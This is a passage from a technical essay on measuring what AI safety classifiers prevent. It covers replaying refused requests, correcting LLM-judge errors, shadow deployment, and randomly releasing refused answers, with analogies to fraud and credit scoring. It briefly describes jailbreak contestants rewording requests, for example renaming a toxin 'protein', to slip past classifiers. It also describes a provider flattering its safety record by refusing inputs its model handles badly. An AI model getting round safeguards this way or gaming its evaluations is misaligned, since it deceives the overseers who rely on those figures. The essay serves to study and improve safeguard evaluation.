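For GPT-5.4, the study's forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates in only 11 of 20 categories, and they were no more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate in 8. An evaluator of deterministic refusals has no previous rate to use, so even a replay with errors of this size could be worth running. But an error by a factor of two matters more when the share is 0.60 than when it is one in 10,000. If the true share were 0.30, recall would still be 0.86, but precision would be half the reported figure.

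### Missing tools, files and permissions

Restoring the context is straightforward for a short text question but can be impossible for an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. The refused request might have been to edit a company's code or search its email, and by the time of the replay, the code and the inbox have changed. Giving the model live access would also be dangerous, because with the classifier off, the model might do the damage the evaluator wants to measure.

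Williams and colleagues addressed this by having another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, for which they had the complete state of the code. To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had a copy of the code from the right date, a database of earlier tool responses, read-only access to network services, and the record of the original session. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge could barely distinguish the two in this test.

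The record of a refused request stops at the refusal, so it contains no tool responses for the task the model never began. The simulator would have to generate more of these responses without a record to draw on, and its realism on refused tasks would need a separate test.

Some requests can't enter the sample. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and API requests, and for technical reasons they also excluded conversations with attached files. They note that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

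Exclusions like these create a new gap in the data. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 refused requests in the running case had attachments or came from users who had not agreed to such use. If the harm share among the other 8,000 is 0.60, they contribute 4,800 to H. The excluded requests could add anywhere from 0 to 2,000, so H lies between 4,800 and 6,800 before accounting for sampling error. Applying the 0.60 to all 10,000 would assume that the excluded requests have the same harm share, but people who attach a chemistry paper or opt out of data collection may ask for different things.

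A replay also produces new dangerous text. The 200 replays above would create about 120 harmful answers, possibly including instructions that the classifier was meant to keep from everyone. A provider can limit the risk by removing names and account details first, restricting access to the answers, and keeping only the grades afterward.

Outside auditors usually can't replay a closed provider's refusals, because they have neither the refused requests nor a way to turn off the classifier. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A public collection is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't contain the requests that a deployed classifier blocked.

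### Replaying with the wrong model

Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. This version seldom declines, so using it for a replay gives reviewers more to grade, but it can overstate H because the comparison system in the running case keeps the model's own refusals. If the helpful-only version gave harmful answers to 180 of the 200 requests, the evaluator would put H at 9,000 and credit the classifier with stopping 3,000 harmful answers that the deployed model would have refused to write anyway.

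The size of this error depends on the requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent a random 10% of the prompts from a jailbreaking contest to several versions of the same system.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Same, with a classifier on the input | 2% |
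| Same, with classifiers on the input and output | 0.5% |

Using the helpful-only model here would overstate by only about two percentage points the share of attacks the classifiers stopped. The gap was larger in the paper's automated tests, where the researchers kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. These are the attacks mentioned earlier, which succeeded 86% of the time against the model with refusal training, so the substitute would have wrongly counted about one in seven as successful.

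Sharma and colleagues think the success rate against the helpful-only model in the table is low because contestants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. For example, one contestant replaced the name of a toxin with the word "protein". The wording of logged requests is also partly a response to the classifier, so replaying them with the classifier turned off doesn't recover what users originally wanted to ask.

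A helpful-only model can still be useful for grading. Sharma and colleagues drew the grading criteria for each question from such a model's answers. The grading was still imperfect, because many of the most successful contestants got high scores with very long answers that mentioned many of the expected details but were probably less useful than the model's.

Complete answers generated offline can also show whether a refusal came too late. For about 10,000 saved answers to jailbreak prompts, the researchers found where the output classifier would have stopped each one and graded only the text up to that point. In 117 cases, the user would already have received harmful information. The assumption that Y(refuse) is 0 therefore fails for some answers stopped partway. It still holds in the running case, where the classifier acts before the model writes anything.

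### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

People can read 200 answers, but most large evaluations use a language model as the grader. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. If the true harm share is θ, the share p that the grader marks as harmful is

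p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ)

The first part counts harmful answers that the grader catches and the second counts harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test:

θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the grader in the running case has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It marked 120 of the 200 replays as harmful, so the corrected share is

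(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.85 = 0.647

H rises from 6,000 to about 6,470, and recall from 0.92 to 0.93.

The evaluator has to estimate the two error rates by comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a set of calibration answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. The correction removes a bias but widens the interval. In the running case, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless calibration answers, the corrected interval runs from 0.56 to 0.75, compared with 0.53 to 0.67 for the uncorrected share.

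Lee and colleagues also show that the best way to divide the labelling work is to check a few answers of each kind first, then label more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In this case, their variance formula implies that an evaluator with 200 calibration labels should use roughly 140 on harmful answers and 60 on harmless ones, because most of the replayed answers are harmful and the grader makes more mistakes on harmful answers.

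The correction works even if the proportion of harmful answers differs between the calibration set and the replays, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. They could easily differ if, for example, an evaluator calibrates on answers from the log, which are mostly in plain language, while many of the replayed answers are in code or a mixture of languages because the user requested that as part of the jailbreak. If sensitivity on the replays is really 0.70, the true share is 0.55 / 0.65, or about 0.85, and the corrected figure of 0.647 is too low by about 2,000 harmful answers.

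*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the error from a mismatch like this is proportional to 1/J, where J is q₀ + q₁ − 1. With the grader above, J is 0.85 and the effect is modest. The automated grader in Hu and colleagues' tests found only 48% of harmful responses, so its J could not exceed 0.48 even if it never flagged a harmless one. Any mismatch would then at least double in the final estimate. With a grader that weak, having people label a few hundred replays would probably be better.

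The same grader can be adequate for refused requests but nearly useless for answered ones. The log contains 989,500 harmless answers. With a specificity of 0.95, the grader would wrongly flag 5% of them, or about 49,500. It would also flag 450 of the 500 harmful answers, for a total of about 49,900 flags. An evaluator who used that total uncorrected would calculate recall as 6,000 / 55,900, or 11%, instead of 92%.

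The formula can't correct this in practice. It returns 500 when given the true specificity of 0.95, but about 1,660 when given 0.951 and a negative number when given 0.949. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require people to label about 180,000 harmless answers.

The count of 500 therefore needs a stricter check. A second grader could examine the 49,900 flagged answers, and people could read those that both graders flag. If the second grader wrongly confirmed 2% of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 harmless answers would remain along with most of the 450 harmful ones, few enough for people to read. This check would still miss the 50 harmful answers that the first grader overlooked. A random sample of unflagged answers would give an upper limit on how many were missed, but it would have to be very large, since only about one in 19,000 unflagged answers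 is harmful.

### Answers that the grader won't grade

A language model used as a grader has its own safeguards and may refuse to grade some text. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) compared how four open models respond to 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The judge, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined to grade 34 of the 800 responses. Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, labeled those by hand and included them in the results.

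The 34 were not a random selection. The judge declined to label 5.5% of the Somali responses and 3% of the English ones. Half of the 34 were unclear, meaning off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language, compared with a third of the responses that the judge did label. Three were harmful, all in Somali, so leaving out the declined rows would have removed 10% of the harmful Somali responses in the study.

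Anthropic had a similar problem when it invited the public to attack a system protected by its classifiers. According to Anthropic's 2025 account of the demonstration, the automatic grader refused about 1% of submissions overall but 10% of those for one of the eight questions. Anthropic estimated that running the grader again with better tools would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

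These rows are missing data, and the evaluator shouldn't assume they resemble the rest. Suppose the grader in the running case had declined 10 of the 200 replays and marked 114 of the other 190 as harmful. Dropping the 10 would give a harmful share of 0.60. Counting them all as harmless would give 0.57, and counting them all as harmful would give 0.62. Declined answers aren't always the most dangerous ones, since only 3 of Dahir's 34 were harmful. The simplest solution is for people to read the declined answers.

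Dahir's results also show why a grader needs more than two labels. The models failed to refuse 303 of the 400 Somali requests, but only 30 of those responses gave substantive help, and the other 273 were unclear. An evaluator who treated every non-refusal in a replay as harmful could overstate H many times over, especially for languages in which the model writes poorly. Dahir kept the raw responses on a local machine and published only totals. This protects the public, but others have to rerun the models to check the labels. The same person translated the prompts, labeled the declined responses and checked the judge, so the checks were not independent.

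### Recording refusals without enforcing them

Replaying old requests requires rebuilding their context, which a provider can avoid by copying requests as they arrive. *PEAR* (2026) describes an industrial search engine that uses both approaches to test changes. New ranking methods first process a fixed set of old requests. Those that do well then process copies of live requests, known as shadow traffic, with up-to-date information about the search environment. A model predicts the quality of the rankings in both stages, so even the shadow traffic doesn't show how users would have reacted.

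For refusals, a provider could do this in two ways. It could enforce the classifier and send a copy of each refused request, or of a random sample, to the same model with the classifier off. This is replay without the delay, and the user still gets a refusal. Or it could run a new classifier on live traffic and record its decisions without acting on them. Users would then receive answers to requests that the new classifier would have refused, and the log would contain the outcomes. In the running case, doing this for a month with no other filter would reveal H exactly, but users would receive all 6,000 harmful answers. If an older classifier stayed in force, the log would still lack answers to everything that classifier refused.

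Anthropic has published two well-known refusal rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, and they measure different things.

| | Published in 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Quantity | Increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers | All queries that the classifier system flagged |
| Traffic | 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
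| Topics | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Enforcement | Test on sampled conversations | Recorded in shadow deployment, according to the main text |

The 0.38% excludes refusals that the model would have made on its own. It is a net increase of 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic states was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is a total for the classifier system, and it also excludes refusals that the model writes itself. Cunningham and colleagues report it from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, which suggests that the system recorded its decisions without blocking anything. But they also define the figure as the share of queries "refused", and in an appendix caption they attribute the rates to the first week after deployment, so it is unclear whether users received these refusals.

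Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The two rates come from different models, topics and units of traffic, so the comparison is loose. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older system on production traffic and found a refusal rate of 0.073%. The new system's rate is only about 32% lower than that. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needed less compute and was harder to break.

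As explained earlier, a refusal rate is not a false-positive rate, but Sharma and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for several of their production figures, including the roughly 44% of Claude.ai traffic that an early prototype refused. The term is reasonable for the prototype, because almost all of those refused requests were presumably harmless, but it becomes less reasonable as the refusal rate falls. Suppose that 0.02% of queries would get a harmful answer without the classifier, and that the classifier catches all of them. At a refusal rate of 44%, about one refusal in 2,200 prevents harm, while at 0.05%, two in five do.

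Cunningham and colleagues report no labels for the flagged queries, and neither precision nor recall can be calculated from the refusal rate alone. Measuring precision would take fairly little labelling, since at a rate of 0.05% a million queries produce 500 flags. If the shadow deployment let the answers through, reviewers could grade the recorded answers. If it didn't, the provider could replay all 500 queries.

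## Answering a random sample of refused requests

Replay can't show what users would have done with the withheld answers. To find out, the provider has to answer some requests it would otherwise refuse. Random release answers each of these requests with a known probability. Lenders and fraud teams have used the method for years, but apparently no one has published results for language-model refusals.

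### Drawing and recording a release

The provider sets a release probability for every request that its classifier would refuse. When such a request arrives, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers if the number is below that probability. A request scoring 0.83 with a release probability of 0.05 therefore has a propensity of 0.05 instead of zero, and its answer gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20.

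The log has to record the classifier's original decision, the release probability at the time, and what the system did. Suppose the provider in the running case releases 5% of its refused requests and 300 of the 500 resulting answers are harmful. Each released request gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. Including the 500 harmful answers to requests the classifier allowed, the estimated number of harmful answers with the classifier off is 500 + 300 × 20 = 6,500 per million requests, or 0.65%. If the log doesn't distinguish released requests from ordinary ones, the evaluator counts 800 harmful answers among 990,500 and reports 0.08%.

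### Stripe's blocked payments

In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe used random release to evaluate its fraud model. Stripe learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it, which can take months.

In his invented example, the model blocks payments that score above 50, except for a random 5%.

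| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraudulent payments | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Precision is 4,000 / 5,000, or 0.80. Recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 0.89. Both figures are for the original policy of blocking everything above 50. With the releases, the system stops 76,000 of the 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 84%.

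Fraud is much rarer in practice than the 9% in the example. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at about one payment in 1,000, so a million payments would include about 1,000 fraudulent ones. If 890 of those scored above 50, a 5% release would let through about 44, and the estimate of 890 would have a standard error of about 130.

Manapat then lets the release probability vary. A payment scoring 55 has a release probability of 0.3, but its random number is too high, so the system blocks it and its outcome stays unknown. Four other payments go through. The talk doesn't state the score of the third one below, but his results hold only if it is between 50 and 62.

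| Score | Probability of going through | Original decision | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Allow | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Allow | Fraudulent | 1 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Block | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | Block | Fraudulent | 5 |

To evaluate a threshold, we add up weights instead of counting payments. The total fraudulent weight is 1 + 5 = 6.

| Threshold | Weight above it | Fraudulent weight above it | Precision | Recall |
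|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 (in force) | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The last row describes a looser policy, which Stripe could not have evaluated from a log without releases. Four payments are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation works with millions. Manapat points out that Stripe can use one such log to test any number of new models and thresholds, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions that are running. Stripe can also train new models on the released payments, using the same weights.

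He warns that the calculation requires independent events, but payments often aren't independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. He solves this by making one random draw per checkout session and allowing or blocking all the attempts in it together.

Repeated attempts at refused requests would also be a security problem. If each attempt had a fresh 5% chance of being answered, someone who sent the same dangerous request 60 times would have a 95% chance of getting an answer. The provider could prevent this by randomly deciding once per account whether to answer, and keeping that decision for a fixed period. Answered requests from the same account would then be related, so 500 answers from 50 accounts would give less information than 500 from different accounts.

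### Why the release probability falls with the score

Manapat imagines a risk team giving him a budget of $10,000 a month in fraud losses to evaluate the model. He would spend most of it on payments scoring just above 50, where the model is least certain, and let through perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those scoring 100. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a similar principle of favouring transactions when the expected cost is lower or the model is more uncertain.

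The probability can also rise with the score if finding out the truth doesn't require letting the harm happen. Insurers, for example, find out whether a claim is fraudulent by investigating it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. Replaying a refused request also doesn't require letting the harm happen, so a provider could safely replay more of its highest-scoring requests.

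We can work out how steeply release probabilities should fall. Divide the refused requests into bands by score. Suppose a band has N requests, a harm share of θ and a release probability of p, and that each harmful answer released has a cost of c. If we multiply the harm share among the released answers by N, the variance of the result is approximately

Nθ(1 − θ) · (1 − p) / p

and the expected cost of the releases is Npθc. The total variance is lowest for a given total cost when p is proportional to √((1 − θ) / c). The release probability should therefore fall as harm becomes more certain, and also as it becomes more serious.

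The next table applies this to the running case, where the true harm share rises linearly from 20% at the threshold to 100% at the top. The four bands of 2,500 requests each then have harm shares of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. All three plans release about 195 harmful answers.

| Release probabilities, lowest band to highest | Harmful answers released from the highest band | Standard error of H |
|---|---|---|
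| 3.25% in every band | 73 | 238 |
| 5.1%, 4.3%, 3.4%, 1.9% | 43 | 224 |
| 10%, 5%, 2%, 1% | 23 | 254 |

The second plan is best if all harmful answers are equally serious, but it is only slightly more precise than equal probabilities. The steepest plan is the least precise of the three, but it releases fewer than a third as many answers from the highest band as the first plan, which matters if those answers are the most dangerous. Manapat says that Stripe's real curve is much flatter than the one he drew for the talk.

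### Rare releases and large weights

A very low release probability makes the estimate unstable. In the running case, one harmful answer released with probability 0.001 stands for 1,000 requests. It adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimated harm rate, when the true rate with the classifier off is only 0.65%.

Suppose the provider uses this probability for all 2,500 requests in the highest band, of which 2,250 would get harmful answers. It would expect to release two or three answers from the band per million requests received, and its estimate of the number of harmful answers in the band would have a typical error of about 1,500. About one time in ten, the provider would release no harmful answers from the band and would therefore estimate that it contained none.

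Stripe had this problem when it tracked precision and recall over the previous 90 days. The estimates jumped, and Manapat traced the jumps to single payments. A payment that the system lets through with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so the estimate changes sharply when the payment enters the 90-day window and again when it leaves.

He suggests calculating the error bars by bootstrapping. The evaluator draws rows from the log at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates precision and recall. Doing this about 1,000 times shows how much the results vary. But the method can't account for answers that were never released. If the log has no harmful answers from the highest band, none of the 1,000 new samples will have any either, and the error bars won't show that any are missing.

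### How many releases are enough

If none of n random releases is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harm share θ is about 3/n, which comes from setting the chance of seeing no harm, (1 − θ)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. With 3,000 releases, the limit is 0.1%. The rule applies when every request had the same probability of release. If the probabilities differed between bands, the evaluator has to apply the rule to each band separately. For example, if 25 releases from the highest band were all harmless, the upper limit for that band would be 11%.

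When some of the answers are harmful, the number of refused requests that must be answered depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. If about 60% of the answers are harmful, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires answering about 370 requests, which would give users about 220 harmful answers.

For rare harms, relative error is more useful. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) estimates how common rule violations are in six Reddit communities, and calculates the sample size needed for a standard error of at most 20% of the estimate. For simple random sampling, that size is (1 − θ) / (0.04θ), where θ is the proportion of violations.

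| True harm share | Releases needed | Harmful answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 10 |
| 10% | 225 | 23 |
| 1% | 2,475 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 24,975 | 25 |

Estimating a harm's rate this precisely requires about 25 cases of it, however rare the harm is. That may be acceptable for insults, but not for workable biological weapon plans.

Nobody checked the blocked cases in the Reddit paper, so its estimate of the moderators' recall had to assume that every removal was correct. The estimate is therefore only an upper limit, like the 95.2% in the running case.

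Measuring users' reactions takes larger samples, because the provider has to compare users whose requests it answers with similar users whom it still refuses. Suppose 3% of refused users cancel their subscriptions and an answer would reduce this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the provider needs about 3,800 requests in each group. If it receives a million requests a month and randomizes only those scoring between 0.80 and 0.82, collecting enough requests takes nearly eight months and releases about 900 harmful answers.

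### What rejected borrowers turned out to be like

The best published figures come from credit. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of loans approved in the normal way.

The random sample includes people whom Monedo would have accepted anyway, so its 66% default rate understates the risk of those it normally rejected. Monedo had accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the people in the sample whom it would have accepted defaulted at the usual 39%, then between 73% and 84% of the others must have defaulted. Most rejections were therefore correct, but roughly a sixth to a quarter of the rejected applicants would have repaid. In the researchers' tests, treating every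 rejected applicant as a bad risk produced the worst of ten scoring models.

The random sample also let them check methods designed to work without one. They trained a scoring model on accepted loans, estimated its performance in four ways, and compared the estimates with its actual performance on the random sample.

| Method | Typical error, area under the ROC curve | Typical error, share of bad loans among those accepted |
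|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Reweighted accepted loans | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust | Not applicable | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Reweighting barely helped, which fits the earlier argument that weights can't replace missing cases. The doubly robust estimator did worse than ignoring the rejected applicants, and the researchers think this was partly because they had to adapt it for credit data. Their own Bayesian method gives each rejected applicant a random outcome based on an earlier model's predicted risk, calculates the result, and averages over many repetitions. It did well here, but it depends on the earlier model's predictions being reasonable. Using a similar method for refusals would mean trusting the classifier's scores.

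*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment with a South African lender that charged 200% annual interest. Loan officers divided the new applicants they had rejected into 787 marginal cases and 705 "egregious" ones, such as suspected frauds. The officers then received computer-generated instructions to approve some of the marginal applicants, with a probability of 0.50 for those with better credit scores and 0.25 for the rest. The egregious cases had no chance of approval.

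The officers followed only 53% of the instructions to approve, because their pay depended partly on repayment. They made 172 of these loans, and 71.5% of the borrowers repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the borrowers accepted normally. The lender had turned away many people who would have repaid. But the officers probably chose the safest of the applicants they were told to approve, so the repayment rate for all 787 might have been lower. A similar bias would affect refusals if a safety team could veto releases, which is another reason to log what the system actually did.

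Karlan and Zinman could also measure how rejection had affected the applicants, which recalculating credit scores could not have shown. Six to twelve months later, those assigned to approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those still rejected, and about 6 points less likely to report hunger in their households, but their mental health was somewhat worse.

Published trials in content moderation have usually measured how filtering affects users, rather than how many of the hidden posts deserved to be hidden. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, with 100,000 users each. Making offensive content less visible had no significant effect on how often people visited, what they read or what they posted, including offensive posts.

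Email filtering is a closer match. A Microsoft patent, *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, describes choosing incoming messages at random, including those the filter has marked as spam, and asking volunteers whether they are junk. The chosen messages are exempt from the filter's usual actions, such as deletion. The volunteers who receive any unwanted messages have agreed to take part, whereas answering a chatbot user's request for a poison could harm an intended victim who has not consented.

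### A minimum probability for auditors

Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version of their classifier that has at least a small probability, ε, of answering any input it would normally decline. The vendor and evaluator would agree on ε. The vendor would not have to reveal the whole classifier, and the evaluator could use the weighting methods described earlier.

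They want a rule because vendors can benefit from declining inputs. They cite a US investigation that found 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. They think this artificially improved Autopilot's safety record. Similarly, a provider could improve its safety figures by refusing requests its model handles badly. They also argue that a copy of the underlying model's predictions would not be enough because the evaluator needs to know how the model performs on the inputs the classifier tends to decline.

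ε determines how precisely the auditor can estimate the harm share. If an auditor sends 10,000 requests that the system would normally refuse, an ε of 0.02 yields about 200 answers, and the 95% interval for a harm share of 0.60 is plus or minus 7 percentage points. An ε of 0.001 yields only about 10 answers, and the interval widens to about plus or minus 30 points. The vendor would need to fix the draw for each request, because an auditor who got a new draw each time it resent a request would eventually receive every answer.

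The proposal is less dangerous because the answers go to an evaluator and not to the public. But an auditor who writes 10,000 test questions can only estimate how often the model would answer those questions harmfully, and that rate may be very different from the rate for real users' refused requests. To estimate H, the auditor would need a random sample of the provider's refused requests, with their full context.

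### Answers that are too dangerous to release

Releasing answers to the public at random is much harder to defend. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 refused requests in the running case would have produced a workable plan for a mass-casualty weapon. With a release probability of 0.02, every million requests would carry an 18% chance of releasing at least one of those plans. A release probability of 0.001 reduces that chance to 1%, but at a million requests a month, it adds up to 11% over a year. In that year the provider would release only about 120 answers, enough to estimate the harm share only to within about 9 percentage points either way.

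Manapat's fraud budget works because fraud losses can be measured in dollars and repaid, which isn't true of deaths. Random release also has smaller benefits here than in fraud detection, where a disputed payment gives Stripe a labelled outcome. If a user poisons someone with a released recipe, the provider will probably never find out. So for the most serious harms, the provider may learn little more from random release than the text of the answer, which it could have read in a replay.

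Researchers have declined to randomize the removal of even much milder content. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the online debate forum ChangeMyView, cites practical and ethical reasons for not randomly changing which comments moderators delete.

A provider could give the worst cases a release probability of zero, as the South African lender did. It would then have to bound their contribution to H, as it does for requests it can't replay. If it excluded 1,000 of the 10,000 refused requests because they concern weapons, the range for H would be 1,000 wide before allowing for sampling error.

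The options differ in whose requests they cover and what they can measure. The last column shows how many harmful answers users would receive for every 200 refused requests sampled, assuming a true harm share of 0.60.

| Option | Requests that the result describes | What it can measure | Harmful answers users receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release from all refused requests | All refused requests | Text and users' later behaviour | 120 |
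| Replay without release | Refused requests that the provider can reconstruct | Text only | 0 |
| Release in low-severity categories | Refused requests in those categories | Text and users' later behaviour | Depends on the category, but less serious |
| Release to vetted users | Requests that vetted users send | Text and those users' later behaviour | Probably fewer, to people less likely to misuse them |
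| Replay, then release the answers graded harmless | Refused requests whose answers pass the grader | Users' later behaviour after a mistaken refusal | 12, if the grader catches 90% |

Replay is the best way to estimate how many harmful answers the classifier prevented when the provider can reconstruct the requests faithfully. It gives the same statistical precision as releasing the same number of answers at random, without sending any to users.

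Releasing the answers makes more sense for questions about users, such as whether refusals drive them away, and in categories where a harmful answer does little damage, which might include crude jokes. The provider would still have to check that it sorts requests reliably, because a disguised request for a weapon could end up among the jokes. Results for crude jokes also wouldn't carry over to chemistry students, who may be more or less likely than joke-writers to leave after a refusal.

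Studying vetted users is reasonable if the provider is considering looser rules for them, but their results, like those from the lenient tiers discussed earlier, generalize poorly to the public.

The last option in the table is the most promising way to measure the effect of mistaken refusals. The system would generate an answer to a refused request, grade it immediately, and discard it if the grader marked it as harmful. It would then release a random half of the remaining answers and refuse the other requests for comparison. With a grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones, about 4,400 answers per million requests would pass. The comparison of cancellation rates described earlier would take less than two months instead of eight, but users would still receive about 520 harmful answers. A grader that caught 99% would reduce this to about 60, and the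 provider could exclude the most dangerous categories before the random draw.

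## Refusals in the middle of a conversation or an agent's task

The methods described so far treat each request as a separate case with one decision and one outcome. In a conversation, the next request depends on what the system did with the last one. If the classifier refuses a user's first question about household cleaners, the log lacks both the answer and the conversation that would have followed. A refusal during an agent's task also leaves later steps out of the log, many of them tool calls such as searches, file edits and emails.

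### Positivity at every turn

Doctors face a similar sequence of decisions when they adjust a drug over several visits. In *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, Dawid and Constantinou (2014) split the probability of a whole course of treatment into the probability of each action and the probability of each new observation, both given the patient's history. The treatment rule fixes the action probabilities, but the observation probabilities have to come from data.

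For a chatbot, the observations are the model's replies and the user's messages. Let hₜ be the history when request t arrives, aₜ the decision to answer or refuse, rₜ the reply that the user sees, and xₜ₊₁ the user's next message. Given the first message, the probability of a conversation under policy π is

p(conversation) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · m(rₜ | hₜ, aₜ) · u(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

Here m describes the model and u describes the user. If users react only to what they have seen in the conversation, m and u are the same under the logging policy and the target policy. They cancel when we divide one probability by the other, and the weight of a logged conversation is the product of the weights of its decisions:

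W = Πₜ [ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Suppose a provider answers each risky request with an independent probability of 0.05 and wants to evaluate a policy that answers everything. A conversation in which the system answered four such requests has a weight of 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000. If 10,000 users start conversations of this kind, there is a 94% chance that none of them gets all four answers, and the estimated harm from complete conversations is then zero. If one user gets all four and the last answer is harmful, the estimate is 160,000 harmful conversations, 16 times the number of conversations that users started.

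*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an example in which the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't prevent this. An evaluator can instead weight each answer only by the decisions up to that turn, so that a harmful second answer has a weight of 400. This often reduces the variance, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) constructs small examples in which it doesn't.

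The provider can avoid most of the problem by making one random draw per conversation, as Stripe does for each checkout session. The weight is then 20 regardless of the number of turns. If users send all four requests either way, the average number of risky answers released is the same as with separate draws for each request. But about 500 of the 10,000 users get all four answers, which is worse if the answers build on one another.

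None of this works if the system is certain to refuse. Sequential positivity requires that, after every history the target policy could produce, the logging policy has some chance of taking each action the target policy might take next. *Backward Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) states a stricter version for medical treatments, in which every option has at least a fixed minimum probability at every stage. According to *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025), violations in practice appear as near-deterministic rules or extremely rare treatment sequences.

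If the system always refuses a request at the first turn, the product is zero for any conversation that begins with an answer to it, so the log contains no such conversation, even if the system would have answered the later requests. A low refusal rate can therefore affect many conversations. If the million requests in the running case form 100,000 conversations of ten requests each, the 10,000 refusals could fall in as few as 1,000 conversations or as many as 10,000. Without further assumptions, the range for the share of conversations with a harmful answer could be 1 percentage point wide in the first case and 10 in the second.

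Users who leave the conversation create another gap in the data. *Estimation of marginal structural models under irregular visits and unmeasured confounder* requires both a treatment and a visit to have a non-zero probability at each stage, since patients don't always come back. If every user left after a first refusal, we could never learn from a log what happens when the system refuses one request and answers the next.

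### What replay can restore

Replaying a refused request supplies the model's next answer, the factor m in the formula, but not u. If the user wrote again, the logged message is a reaction to the refusal ("Why won't you tell me?") and would make no sense after an answer. To continue the conversation, the evaluator has to find a substitute for each missing part, and each substitute adds an assumption.

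| Missing part | Substitute | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's next answer | Replay with the classifier off | The model, context and settings match the original |
| The user's next message | A language model playing the user | It reacts to an answer as the real user would have |
| The results of tool calls | A copy of the files, databases and services | The copy matches their state at the refusal and responds as they would have |

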